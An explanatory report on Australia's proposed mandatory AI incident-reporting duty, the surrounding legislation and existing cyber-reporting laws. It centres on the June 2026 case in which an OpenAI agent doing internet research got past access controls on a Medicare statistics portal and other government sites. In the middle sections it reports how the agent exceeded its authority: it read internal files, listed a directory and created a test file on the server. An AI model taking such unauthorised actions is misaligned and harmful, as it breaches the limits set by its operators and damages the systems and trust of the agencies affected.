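# Mandatory AI incident reporting in Australia's November 2026 safeguards package

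## What did Australia announce in November 2026, and is it law yet?

Mandatory AI incident reporting legally requires companies that develop artificial intelligence to notify a public authority when one of their systems causes harm, nearly causes it, or behaves in a way its developer did not intend. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government promised to introduce such a requirement, but it is not law yet. By early December the government had not published a bill, and companies do not have to report anything under the new scheme until Parliament passes one.

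The duty would apply to frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced AI models. It is one of six duties that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants to include in the Australian AI Standards, national legislation that is still being prepared. A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties. The announcement followed an incident in June 2026, when an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) belonging to the US company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The government did not learn of the incident until September.

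The rules are still proposals, although some coverage gives the impression that they already exist. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, used a headline beginning "Australia Legislates", but a few lines later gave early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. White's title, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, gives a similar impression, but the opening sentence mentions only "plans to introduce" the obligations. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* is more accurate, describing proposed measures that form part of proposed legislation. Ten days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as "planned".

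Disclosure is still largely a matter of company choice. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. They were describing the industry in general, and Australia's older privacy and cyber security laws already impose some reporting duties. The November promise will not add to those duties until it becomes an Act.

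### Two releases on one day

The Prime Minister issued two separate media releases on 10 November. *New Australian AI safety and security protections* contains the plan for the six duties and the regulator. *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents* covers the aftermath of the Medicare incident. The government published the second release alongside the 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, and accepted all 18.

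The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led that review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents, lists the department's partners as Services Australia, whose portal the OpenAI agent had entered; the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security; the AI Safety Institute; the Office of AI; and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. In the release, Albanese and three other ministers called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate".

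The two releases are part of the same policy process. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review, dated 24 September 2026, directed the reviewers to advise on reporting obligations, thresholds, pathways and systems, and said their work should inform the development of the AI Standards, among other things. The review therefore fed into the legislation that Albanese announced on the day its recommendations came out. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, the government did not release the review's findings or the report itself, so outsiders can read the recommendations but not the reasons for them.

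### The six duties

Under the plan, as the Guardian reported it and Bot Mutiny relayed it, a frontier AI company would have to:

1. keep security controls in place through every stage of a model's development and deployment;
2. identify and manage the serious risks associated with its models;
3. notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of its models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it handles such risks;
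6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

Incident notification is one item in this list, but it depends on the others. A company can report only the incidents it notices, which depends heavily on its security controls and risk management. Independent evaluation would give the government some knowledge of a model's behaviour that doesn't depend on what the company decides to report. The duty to keep up with updated rules may also matter, because it suggests that ministers want room to change the detail after the Act is in force. Matters such as reporting deadlines could end up in subordinate rules, which the government can revise without a new Act of Parliament, but nothing published so far settles whether they will.

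Press accounts also differ on what counts as an incident. The summary in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions reporting of AI security breaches. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express, says companies would notify the government of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", meaning model conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Such behavior can occur without a security breach, so this version would cover many more events. The government has not yet published a definition of a reportable incident.

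### The planned regulator and the AI Safety Institute

No regulator exists yet. Albanese told reporters in Canberra that the government would set one up under the same legislation that creates the standards, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). It would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and could impose "significant penalties", although the government has given no figures. Its powers, budget, place within government and opening date depend on the bill.

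Australia already has an AI Safety Institute, which is easy to confuse with the similarly named regulator in the November 2026 plan. Ayres and Charlton's ministerial release of November 2025, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, gave the Institute the technical advisory tasks of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on potential risks. Under the 2026 plan, the Institute is to carry out independent safety assessments of models, and the separate regulator is to enforce the law. If a company refused to let a model be evaluated, or delayed or withheld an incident report, the regulator would be responsible for acting against it.

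A third body, the Office of AI, sits inside PM&C. An August briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), describes the office's role as coordinating the design of the new standards and drawing together AI work across government. Its officials will therefore have a large part in designing the reporting duty. In the reported wording, the notices would go to "the Australian government", with no specific body named.

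### "Mandatory" in one place, "consider" in another

The government's announcement goes further on incident reporting than the rapid review does. According to Xinhua, Albanese told reporters that the standards will require companies to "rapidly provide mandatory notification of incidents to the government". Recommendation 3 of the review, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that the published review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date.

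The ministers wrote that the government "accepts the recommendations and has commenced work to implement them". Recommendation 3 asks the government only to consider mandatory reporting, so accepting it means that officials must examine the option and ministers must reach a view. The government could still settle for a voluntary scheme if it found mandatory reporting unworkable. Acceptance is a statement of policy, for which ministers answer to Parliament and to voters. It has no legal force, so a company could not be in breach of it.

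The government made the firmer commitment in the other release, which promised legislated duties and a regulator to enforce them. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian wrote that the government "would consider" the six obligations, whereas Xinhua and The New Indian Express reported that standards will or would require them. The second reading is more convincing, because Albanese spoke of a regulator able to penalise "AI companies doing the wrong thing", which suggests the measure is no longer just under consideration. It is reasonable to conclude that the government has decided there will be a reporting duty but has not decided, or at least has not disclosed, what the duty will contain.

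The reviewers may have stopped at "consider" because officials usually leave decisions about new legislation to ministers, and these reviewers knew that separate work on the standards was under way. They may also have had doubts about cost or feasibility. We can't tell which without the full report.

### From voluntary guidance to a promised law

Australian policy on AI safety had rested mostly on guidance. In September 2024 the federal industry department published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard of ten guardrails and consulted on making guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings, but the mandatory version did not go ahead. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 was meant "to give guidance" to industry, researchers, governments and the public, according to *Australian govt releases national AI plan*, a news report based on Xinhua's coverage. The plan's main safety institution was the new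 AI Safety Institute, which was to start evaluating AI capabilities in 2026.

The change of direction came in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, opened by recalling the free-market economics of Thatcher's Britain and Reagan's United States in the 1980s, and said Australia had made a different choice. In a more concrete accompanying release of the same title, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised "a set of Australian Standards for AI" that would build on the government's existing expectations of data centres. But in a July release on AI safety priorities, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton still presented their measures as delivery of the National AI Plan.

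In July, it was not obvious that the standards would cover the safety of frontier models. The government opened a consultation on them in September, which included a proposal that companies report "rogue AI" incidents. The journalist who covered it for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, wrote that they were "pleasantly surprised" to find safety arrangements for frontier models there, because experts had been pressing for them and the subject "had not really been raised yet" (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*).

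That note is dated 18 September, so the idea of a reporting duty was probably in circulation before ministers heard about the Medicare incident. OpenAI notified the government only in mid-September, days before the consultation became public, and officials seldom write a national consultation paper in less than a week, although someone could have added a paragraph late. Mills describes the November obligations as triggered by the incident, and the Associated Press likewise presents the regulator as a response to it. But the incident explains the haste and political weight of the November package better than it explains where the idea of a reporting duty came from.

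OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in early October that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Support in principle commits a company to little while the definition of an incident, the deadline and the penalties are undecided. The argument over the bill is therefore likely to concern those details more than whether companies must report at all.

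The European Union and California already have incident reporting rules for advanced AI models in law, so Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" in this field is generous for incident reporting.

### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Kwon was speaking to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan committee that Parliament set up in August 2026. It was due to report by 30 November and finished early. Its final report makes more than 40 recommendations, on subjects from copyright to consultation with workers, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (24 November). The committee wants a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, and it supports an AI safety regulator, noting that the Prime Minister had already flagged one on 10 November. It also recommended conditions on companies that train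 advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The government has yet to legislate on any of these proposals.

Neither article lists a recommendation on incident reporting. This is weak evidence that the report lacks one, because both are short articles for business readers about a long report.

The committee had sent Albanese a letter of interim advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua, it proposed that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and cited the late disclosure of the Medicare breach as proof that safeguards were needed. Four weeks later, Albanese instead announced a notification duty, under which the company detects the event, judges whether it must be reported and sends the notice. An expert inside the company could report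 without waiting for management to make that judgement, but the arrangement would be much more intrusive, and Australia might struggle to impose it on laboratories in California. The reported list of six duties includes independent evaluation of models but no resident experts.

The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government vetted the letter before it went out, and one senator's worry about interference. If the accusation is right, the letter is a less reliable guide to what the committee's members themselves thought.

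### When could it become law?

Published dates for the bill vary. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters reported that the government plans to introduce the legislation in Parliament "next year". Mills gives the narrower "early 2027", but the article's summary doesn't name an official as the source. Xinhua and The New Indian Express reported the announcement without giving a date for the bill. It is safest to say that the government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, possibly early in the year, though the evidence for that timing is much weaker.

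Once the bill is introduced, both houses must pass it in the same form, the Governor-General must assent to it, and its provisions must commence, which could be months after assent for a scheme that needs a new regulator. The governing Labor Party has no majority in the Senate and will need votes from other senators. The committee's report is mildly encouraging for the government, because the committee supported a regulator and one of its co-chairs, Senator Jonno Duniam, belongs to the opposition Liberal Party. However, senators who support a regulator may not support a particular reporting duty, and they could still change the duty's scope or deadline.

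New rules under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 take effect on 10 December 2026. They require organisations to explain certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Mills lists these rules alongside the AI package, but they are a separate reform, and the incident-reporting duty does not take effect with them.

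## What happened at the Medicare statistics portal, and why did the government learn of it so late?

An experimental OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026 while doing research for the company. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later.

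Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled in Parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, gives a timeline based on them.

### The access in June

The portal is a public website where anyone can download totals, such as Medicare spending, without giving their name. Its server also holds program files and settings that the public is not supposed to see.

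OpenAI was running the model internally for training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got past the access controls without an account or password. This happened around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

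OpenAI wrote in its September email to Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said its review had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. Albanese said publicly on 24 September that the agent had accessed public and non-public files on a portal containing non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

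Albanese also said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). This doesn't rule out access, but the portal publishes totals rather than individual records, which makes his statement easier to believe.

Some early coverage doubted that the model had written anything to the server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that Albanese alleged it had, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The September email largely resolves this doubt, since OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks before Albanese spoke. Albanese referred to "files", though, while OpenAI described a single small file.

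The Straits Times called the incursion the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). It was probably not a great technical feat. OpenAI's Jason Kwon later described it to the parliamentary inquiry as "not super-sophisticated".

### Other systems

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian systems involved, and the count rose as OpenAI kept looking. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported four agencies on 29 September. A week later, the company had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By 10 October there was a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the same hearing,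 *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. Anthropic, a rival developer, said at the hearing that it had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

### From OpenAI to the Prime Minister's office

The table gives dates in Australian time, mostly from Information Age. The dates for the report to the Australian Signals Directorate (15 September) and the later contact (22 September) come from the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

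| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gains access to the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin to test whether the vulnerability is real, and alert technology executives |
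| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability; Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident and PM&C releases the terms of the rapid review |

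Sources differ on some of these dates, mostly because of time zones. In Australian time, the notification came 83 days after the breach. The widely quoted figure of 84 days uses the dates Albanese gave, 18 June for the breach and 10 September for the notification, but the first is the American date and the second is the Australian one.

The exact date of discovery is unclear. OpenAI says it found the activity in "mid-August", and the tabled documents show only that its security team had written up the incident by 12 August. The team could have noticed it somewhat earlier, in which case OpenAI waited longer before telling anyone.

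Different parts of the government also learned of the incident at different times. Services Australia had the email on 10 September and read it on 11 September, but the Prime Minister's office did not hear until about eight days later, when the consultation on the Australian AI Standards was already public.

### Three delays

News of the access took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the incident and at least 29 more to notify Services Australia. The news then took nine days to move through government. A legal deadline for companies would have affected these three periods very differently.

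Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the access when it happened. OpenAI found it later while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it started after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

A reporting deadline is usually counted from a trigger, which may be an event or someone's knowledge of it. If the trigger is the company's awareness of an incident, the deadline does nothing to shorten the first 54 days. It could even discourage companies from searching their records, because the countdown doesn't start until they find an incident. Searching is also expensive. In early October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to review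 around 50 petabytes of data for possible misalignment.

A deadline that ran from the incident itself would put more pressure on companies to monitor their models, but they could miss the deadline without knowing that anything had happened. A separate duty to monitor would probably be a better remedy for slow detection. The planned duties on security controls and risk management could include one if the bill is specific enough.

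A deadline would have made the most difference to the decision to notify. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of 12 August, Services Australia would have had a notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the access.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's account, the company waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed report, and it says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It is hard to see why a notice of that length needed another month, even if the investigation did. There is still a reasonable case for checking first, because an early notice may be wrong and an agency can waste time on a false alarm.

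If the reporting period began only when a company had confirmed an incident, OpenAI could have argued that for much of August it was still establishing the facts. A rule that required a short first notice on reasonable suspicion, followed by a fuller report, would leave less room for that argument.

The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of the delay, though OpenAI's choice of email address contributed. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. They found it on a Friday afternoon and began validating the vulnerability on Monday. The Australian Signals Directorate heard on Tuesday, about four days before the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute.

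The inbox was suitable for reporting a weakness in a website, but it was a poor place to tell a government that an AI model had broken into one of its systems. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and on 14 September the agency's chief information security officer was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". This wording may have led staff to treat the email as a routine bug report, although the email did state that an OpenAI model had used the weakness.

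A deadline for companies would not have shortened this stage, because OpenAI had already sent the notice. A designated recipient with staff on duty would help, as would a rule about whom that recipient must alert.

The government might have learned of the incident sooner from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's security team had known about the incident for weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

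### OpenAI's apology and the government's judgement

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, Australian time, in a blog post titled *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and that it should have handled its response better. It called the episode a new kind of cyber incident and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. It also promised funding for cyber defences and a local response task force.

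Kwon repeated the apology before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 6 October. In the opening statement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Kwon said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". Kwon thus admitted only that nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do it, which is narrower than the blog post's admission that they lacked permission. The government was considering at the time whether the access had broken Australian law.

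Kwon was more direct about the delay, saying that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. OpenAI had learned, Kwon said, that it is better to give notice "even with partial information" and to use channels that reach several parts of government. These lessons correspond to the second and third delays. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is fair advice, given how easily the model seems to have got in, but it does not excuse the month of silence.

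Albanese criticised OpenAI's response when he announced the incident (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" at the hearing. In November, ministers described the disclosure as "inadequate", which OpenAI had already conceded.

The criticism is well founded for the 29 days or more in which OpenAI knew and told nobody in Australia, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole delay. OpenAI could not disclose what it had not yet found, although one can fault it for running a model with fewer safeguards on the open internet without watching it closely enough. After 10 September the government was also slow. Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI for details, even though the company had offered a briefing in its first email.

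Ministers' staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, according to tabled messages reported by Information Age. A mandatory scheme would have to address public announcements as well, because they serve a different purpose from confidential reports to government and may need different timing.

### The rapid review

The government commissioned the rapid review within days of the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. In the terms of reference, PM&C described the incident as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task", which is milder than "rogue AI agent", the phrase in the Prime Minister's November release. PM&C asked whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements were fit for a cyber incident involving AI.

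The terms covered the government's conduct as well as OpenAI's. Reviewers were to examine the reporting rules for companies, who does what inside government during an AI incident, and how agencies pass warnings upwards, which was the problem in the nine days after OpenAI's email. They were also to consider what AI companies should have to share during an incident, how to protect government networks, and whether current offences and penalties were strong enough. The background section mentioned Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

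Services Australia helped carry out the review, although the review partly concerned its own handling of the email. It made practical sense to involve its staff, who knew the facts best. But the findings are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how frankly the reviewers assessed the agency's share of the delay.

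## Which Australian reporting duties already exist, and do they reach AI developers?

Australia has four main duties to report cyber and data incidents, and none of them required OpenAI to tell anyone that its model had entered the Medicare statistics portal. Each duty applies to an organisation when something happens to its own systems, data or money, so an AI developer must report when it is the victim but not when its model breaks into someone else's system.

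| Law or standard | Who reports | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | The entity responsible for a critical asset | A cyber security incident affecting the asset | 12 or 72 hours after becoming aware | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and some critical infrastructure entities | A ransomware or extortion payment | 72 hours after paying, or learning of a payment on their behalf | Australian Signals Directorate |
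| Privacy Act 1988 | Federal agencies and most larger businesses | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days of assessment | Information Commissioner and affected people |
| Prudential Standard CPS 234 | Banks, insurers and superannuation funds | A material information security incident | 72 hours after becoming aware | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority |

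### Critical infrastructure incidents

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (SOCI Act) lists 22 classes of critical asset, from electricity networks and hospitals to ports and data storage services. For each class it identifies a "responsible entity", normally the owner, operator or licence holder, which must report cyber security incidents that affect the asset.

*Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* (Department of Home Affairs, March 2026) sets out the current deadlines. An entity must report to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident that materially disrupts essential goods or services. It has 72 hours for any other incident that affects the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality, or is likely to. An entity can report by telephone first and follow up in writing, within 84 hours for the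 more serious incidents and 48 hours for the others.

A company also "becomes aware" of an incident when its staff should have known about it. In one of the department's examples, a system flags something odd at 4 am in a company with no night staff, and the company becomes aware at 9 am, when somebody is due to look. In another, a help desk is supposed to review tickets within two hours but leaves one until the next day, and the deadline runs from the end of the two hours. A company therefore can't gain time by neglecting its own procedures, though it can by setting undemanding ones.

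The department also tells entities not to delay a report while they gather more information, because they can send the details later. In August, OpenAI instead held back its notice to Services Australia until it had finished investigating.

The SOCI Act defines a cyber security incident broadly enough to cover what an AI agent might do. Unauthorised access to data or programs qualifies, as does unauthorised modification. According to the Department of Home Affairs, access can qualify even if it was unintentional and nobody knows who was responsible. But Parliament did not write the definition with autonomous software in mind. Access is unauthorised when "the person is not entitled to cause" it, and an AI model is not a person. A court would probably treat the company running the model as the person who caused the access.

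Failed attempts mostly fall outside the duty. The department requires a report once an intruder has begun to exploit a system, even if the victim then stops the attack, but only encourages reports of earlier scanning and probing. If the model's unsuccessful attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare never got past that stage, even an organisation that the Act covers would not have had to report it.

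### Ransomware payments

The Cyber Security Act 2024 contains a narrower duty, which took effect on 30 May 2025. A business that pays an extortionist must report the payment to ASD within 72 hours (Department of Home Affairs, *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting*). If someone else pays on its behalf, the 72 hours can run from when the business finds out, according to the explanatory statement to the reporting rules (Australian Government, 2025).

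A business has to report only if it meets three conditions, according to a companion document from the Department of Home Affairs. It must fall within the Act's definition, a cyber security incident must have affected it directly or indirectly, and it must have made a payment or know that another entity has paid on its behalf. A company that suffers a serious attack and refuses to pay therefore has nothing to report under this law, though it may under another.

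The definition excludes Commonwealth and state bodies (law firm Clayton Utz, *Navigating Australia’s first standalone Cyber Security Act 2024 (Cth)*).

The main change in 2026 was stricter enforcement. The government had favoured education over penalties in the first months of ransomware payment reporting, but that period ended on 1 January, according to *Ransomware payment reporting is now in enforcement mode* (Briggs, 2026), an article on an IT services company's website. Briggs puts the maximum civil penalty for a missed report at A$19,800, which is a small sum for a frontier AI company.

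### Breaches of personal information

The Privacy Act 1988 applies more widely than the other three. Its Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, which began in February 2018, covers most federal agencies and businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million, plus some smaller businesses such as private health providers. It also applies to foreign companies that carry on business in Australia.

An "eligible data breach" involves unauthorised access to, unauthorised disclosure of, or loss of personal information that an organisation holds. The breach must also be likely to cause serious harm to at least one person, and the organisation must have failed to prevent that harm by acting quickly.

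Under the scheme, an organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach must assess it and take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe an eligible breach occurred, it must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable. An organisation could therefore comply and still give notice more than a month after it first suspected a breach. In 2023 the government agreed in principle to a 72-hour limit for notifying the Commissioner, but the 2024 amending Act did not include it.

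The Privacy Act allows 30 days because organisations need time to work out whose data was involved and how badly those people could be harmed. OpenAI made a similar argument for its own delay, but it already knew that its model had been inside a government server. The Privacy Act's threshold depends on harm to individuals, which can be harder to establish.

### Incidents at banks, insurers and superannuation funds

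CPS 234 is a binding standard issued by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and most superannuation funds. Since July 2019 it has required these institutions to notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of an information security incident that materially affected, or could have materially affected, them or their customers. They must also notify APRA of any information security incident they have reported to another regulator, in Australia or abroad.

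APRA requires institutions to report some security weaknesses even if no incident has occurred. An institution that finds a material flaw in its security controls, and does not expect to fix it in good time, must report it within 10 business days. A version of this rule for AI developers might cover a company that found its models could leave their test environment but had no evidence that one had done so. The other three duties include no similar rule. The SOCI Act covers imminent incidents, but a persistent flaw does not necessarily mean that an incident is imminent.

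### Why OpenAI had no duty to report

All four duties are framed around the organisation affected by an incident. On ASD's reporting form, which the Department of Home Affairs reproduces in its guidance, the organisation details "should be of the affected entity". A later question offers two choices for how the incident came to light, discovery by the organisation or notice from a third party. The incident types include phishing, ransomware and unauthorised access, but an AI developer reporting its own model's conduct would have to adapt a form designed for the affected organisation.

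OpenAI was not the responsible entity for the Medicare portal, so the SOCI Act did not require it to report the access. The duty to report ransom payments and APRA's reporting rules did not apply either, because OpenAI paid no ransom and APRA does not supervise it. The Privacy Act very probably applies to OpenAI, because it sells services to Australians, but only covers personal information that OpenAI holds. If the model had reached patient records on the government's server, Services Australia would have been responsible for notifying the breach. OpenAI might have held a copy of those records in its logs, and a later leak of that copy could have been OpenAI's own breach.

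A developer can also come under the SOCI Act if it stores or processes business-critical data for a government or for the operator of another critical asset, because its facilities may then count as a "critical data storage or processing asset". The Act excludes assets outside Australia, so servers overseas would not count. The developer would have to report only incidents that affected, or were likely to affect, those facilities. If a model running there broke into a stranger's website, and this neither affected the facilities nor was likely to, the developer would not have to report it under this duty.

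The Act's examples of unauthorised access include an "agent" who exceeds their authority. "Agent" has its ordinary legal meaning here, a person acting for the responsible entity, so the example is not a rule about AI agents.

OpenAI therefore broke none of these four rules by staying silent from mid-August to 10 September. This does not settle whether the access itself was an offence.

OpenAI could have reported voluntarily through the Australian Signals Directorate's website or telephone hotline, but no law required it to use either. The directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, published on 26 October, urges organisations and individuals to use these channels if they observe suspicious activity, incidents or vulnerabilities.

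### Did Services Australia have to report?

The SOCI Act probably did not apply to the portal, even though Services Australia runs one of the country's most important public systems. A Commonwealth-owned asset is critical infrastructure under the Act only if the responsible minister declares it to be or the rules prescribe it. The minister can make declarations privately and the register of critical assets is secret, so outsiders cannot completely rule out that the portal was covered, but a website that publishes Medicare totals would be an unlikely candidate.

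If a private company hosted the portal, the company might have had its own duty as a data storage provider. But the Act requires the service to relate to business-critical data, which includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. Published statistics would not normally qualify.

The Privacy Act applies to Services Australia, but the ransomware law excludes it and CPS 234 does not cover it. If the intruder had reached patient records, the agency would have needed to assess the breach and might have had to notify the Commissioner and the patients. Nothing made public suggests that the intruder reached those records. So an intrusion can be serious enough for a prime minister to announce and still not be an eligible data breach.

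Services Australia was still subject to government policy. The Protective Security Policy Framework and ASD's guidelines direct federal agencies to report significant cyber incidents to ASD. These are administrative instructions, and an agency that ignores them answers to its minister and to auditors. They do seem to produce reports. The federal audit office, ANAO, noted that government entities accounted for 31% of the cyber security incidents reported to ASD in 2022–23, though that figure doesn't show how many incidents went unreported.

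The same audit found that neither Services Australia nor AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, was well placed to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery after a significant or reportable incident, according to APO's summary, *Management of cyber security incidents*. Services Australia agreed to 10 recommendations. The audit was about recovery more than reporting, so it is only indirect evidence of how Services Australia would handle an email like OpenAI's.

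It is unclear whether the agency would have met a SOCI deadline if one had applied. Staff read the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, so a 72-hour deadline counted from then would have expired on Monday afternoon. They notified ASD on Tuesday, the day they confirmed the vulnerability. The report would have been late if awareness began with the email, but on time if it began with the confirmation. The department's guidance gives some support to both readings because it refers to both confirmation and what staff should have known.

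### The gap a developer duty would fill

Rules of this kind suit ordinary hacking because criminals and foreign intelligence services won't report themselves, so the victim is usually the only party a government can sensibly require to report. An AI developer, by contrast, is an identifiable company that may hold detailed records of its model's actions and may be willing to admit to them.

Extending the existing duties to every government website would not have revealed the Medicare incident sooner, because Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. Only OpenAI was able to report it in August.

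The developer can also connect incidents at different organisations. Each affected organisation sees only the intrusion into its own system, while OpenAI could see that its models had entered several systems. A government relying on victims' reports would have to find that pattern itself, assuming every victim noticed and reported the intrusion.

Some events have no outside victim. The rapid review's terms of reference, as set out by PM&C, covered reporting for "AI-identified cyber vulnerabilities" and "cyber-related AI safety incidents" as well as AI-driven attacks. A model might find a serious weakness in widely used software, or try to escape a test environment and fail. Little in either case would trigger the four duties, because there may not yet have been an incident affecting anyone's system.

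The gap follows from the government's earlier choice to build on existing laws. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described those laws as "largely technology-neutral" and proposed that regulators report any gaps to the AI Safety Institute. Neutral wording partly helped, since unauthorised access counts as an incident whether a person or a model is behind it. But the laws require only certain entities to report, and the plan did not address that limit.

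Even if developers had to report incidents, victims would still need to report them, because OpenAI could describe the model's actions, but Services Australia was better able to say what the files contained and whether anyone was at risk.

### Where the duties would overlap

The planned duty would add to the existing ones for any company that is both an AI developer and a regulated entity. Suppose a frontier AI company runs a data centre in Australia that stores customer records for a bank. One of the company's own models escapes its restrictions, reads the records and disrupts the storage service. The company could have to report to ASD under the SOCI Act within 12 or 72 hours, depending on how badly essential services were affected. It might also have to assess a data breach under the Privacy Act. The bank would have 72 hours to notify APRA if the incident was material. The new law would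 also require the AI company to report what the model did.

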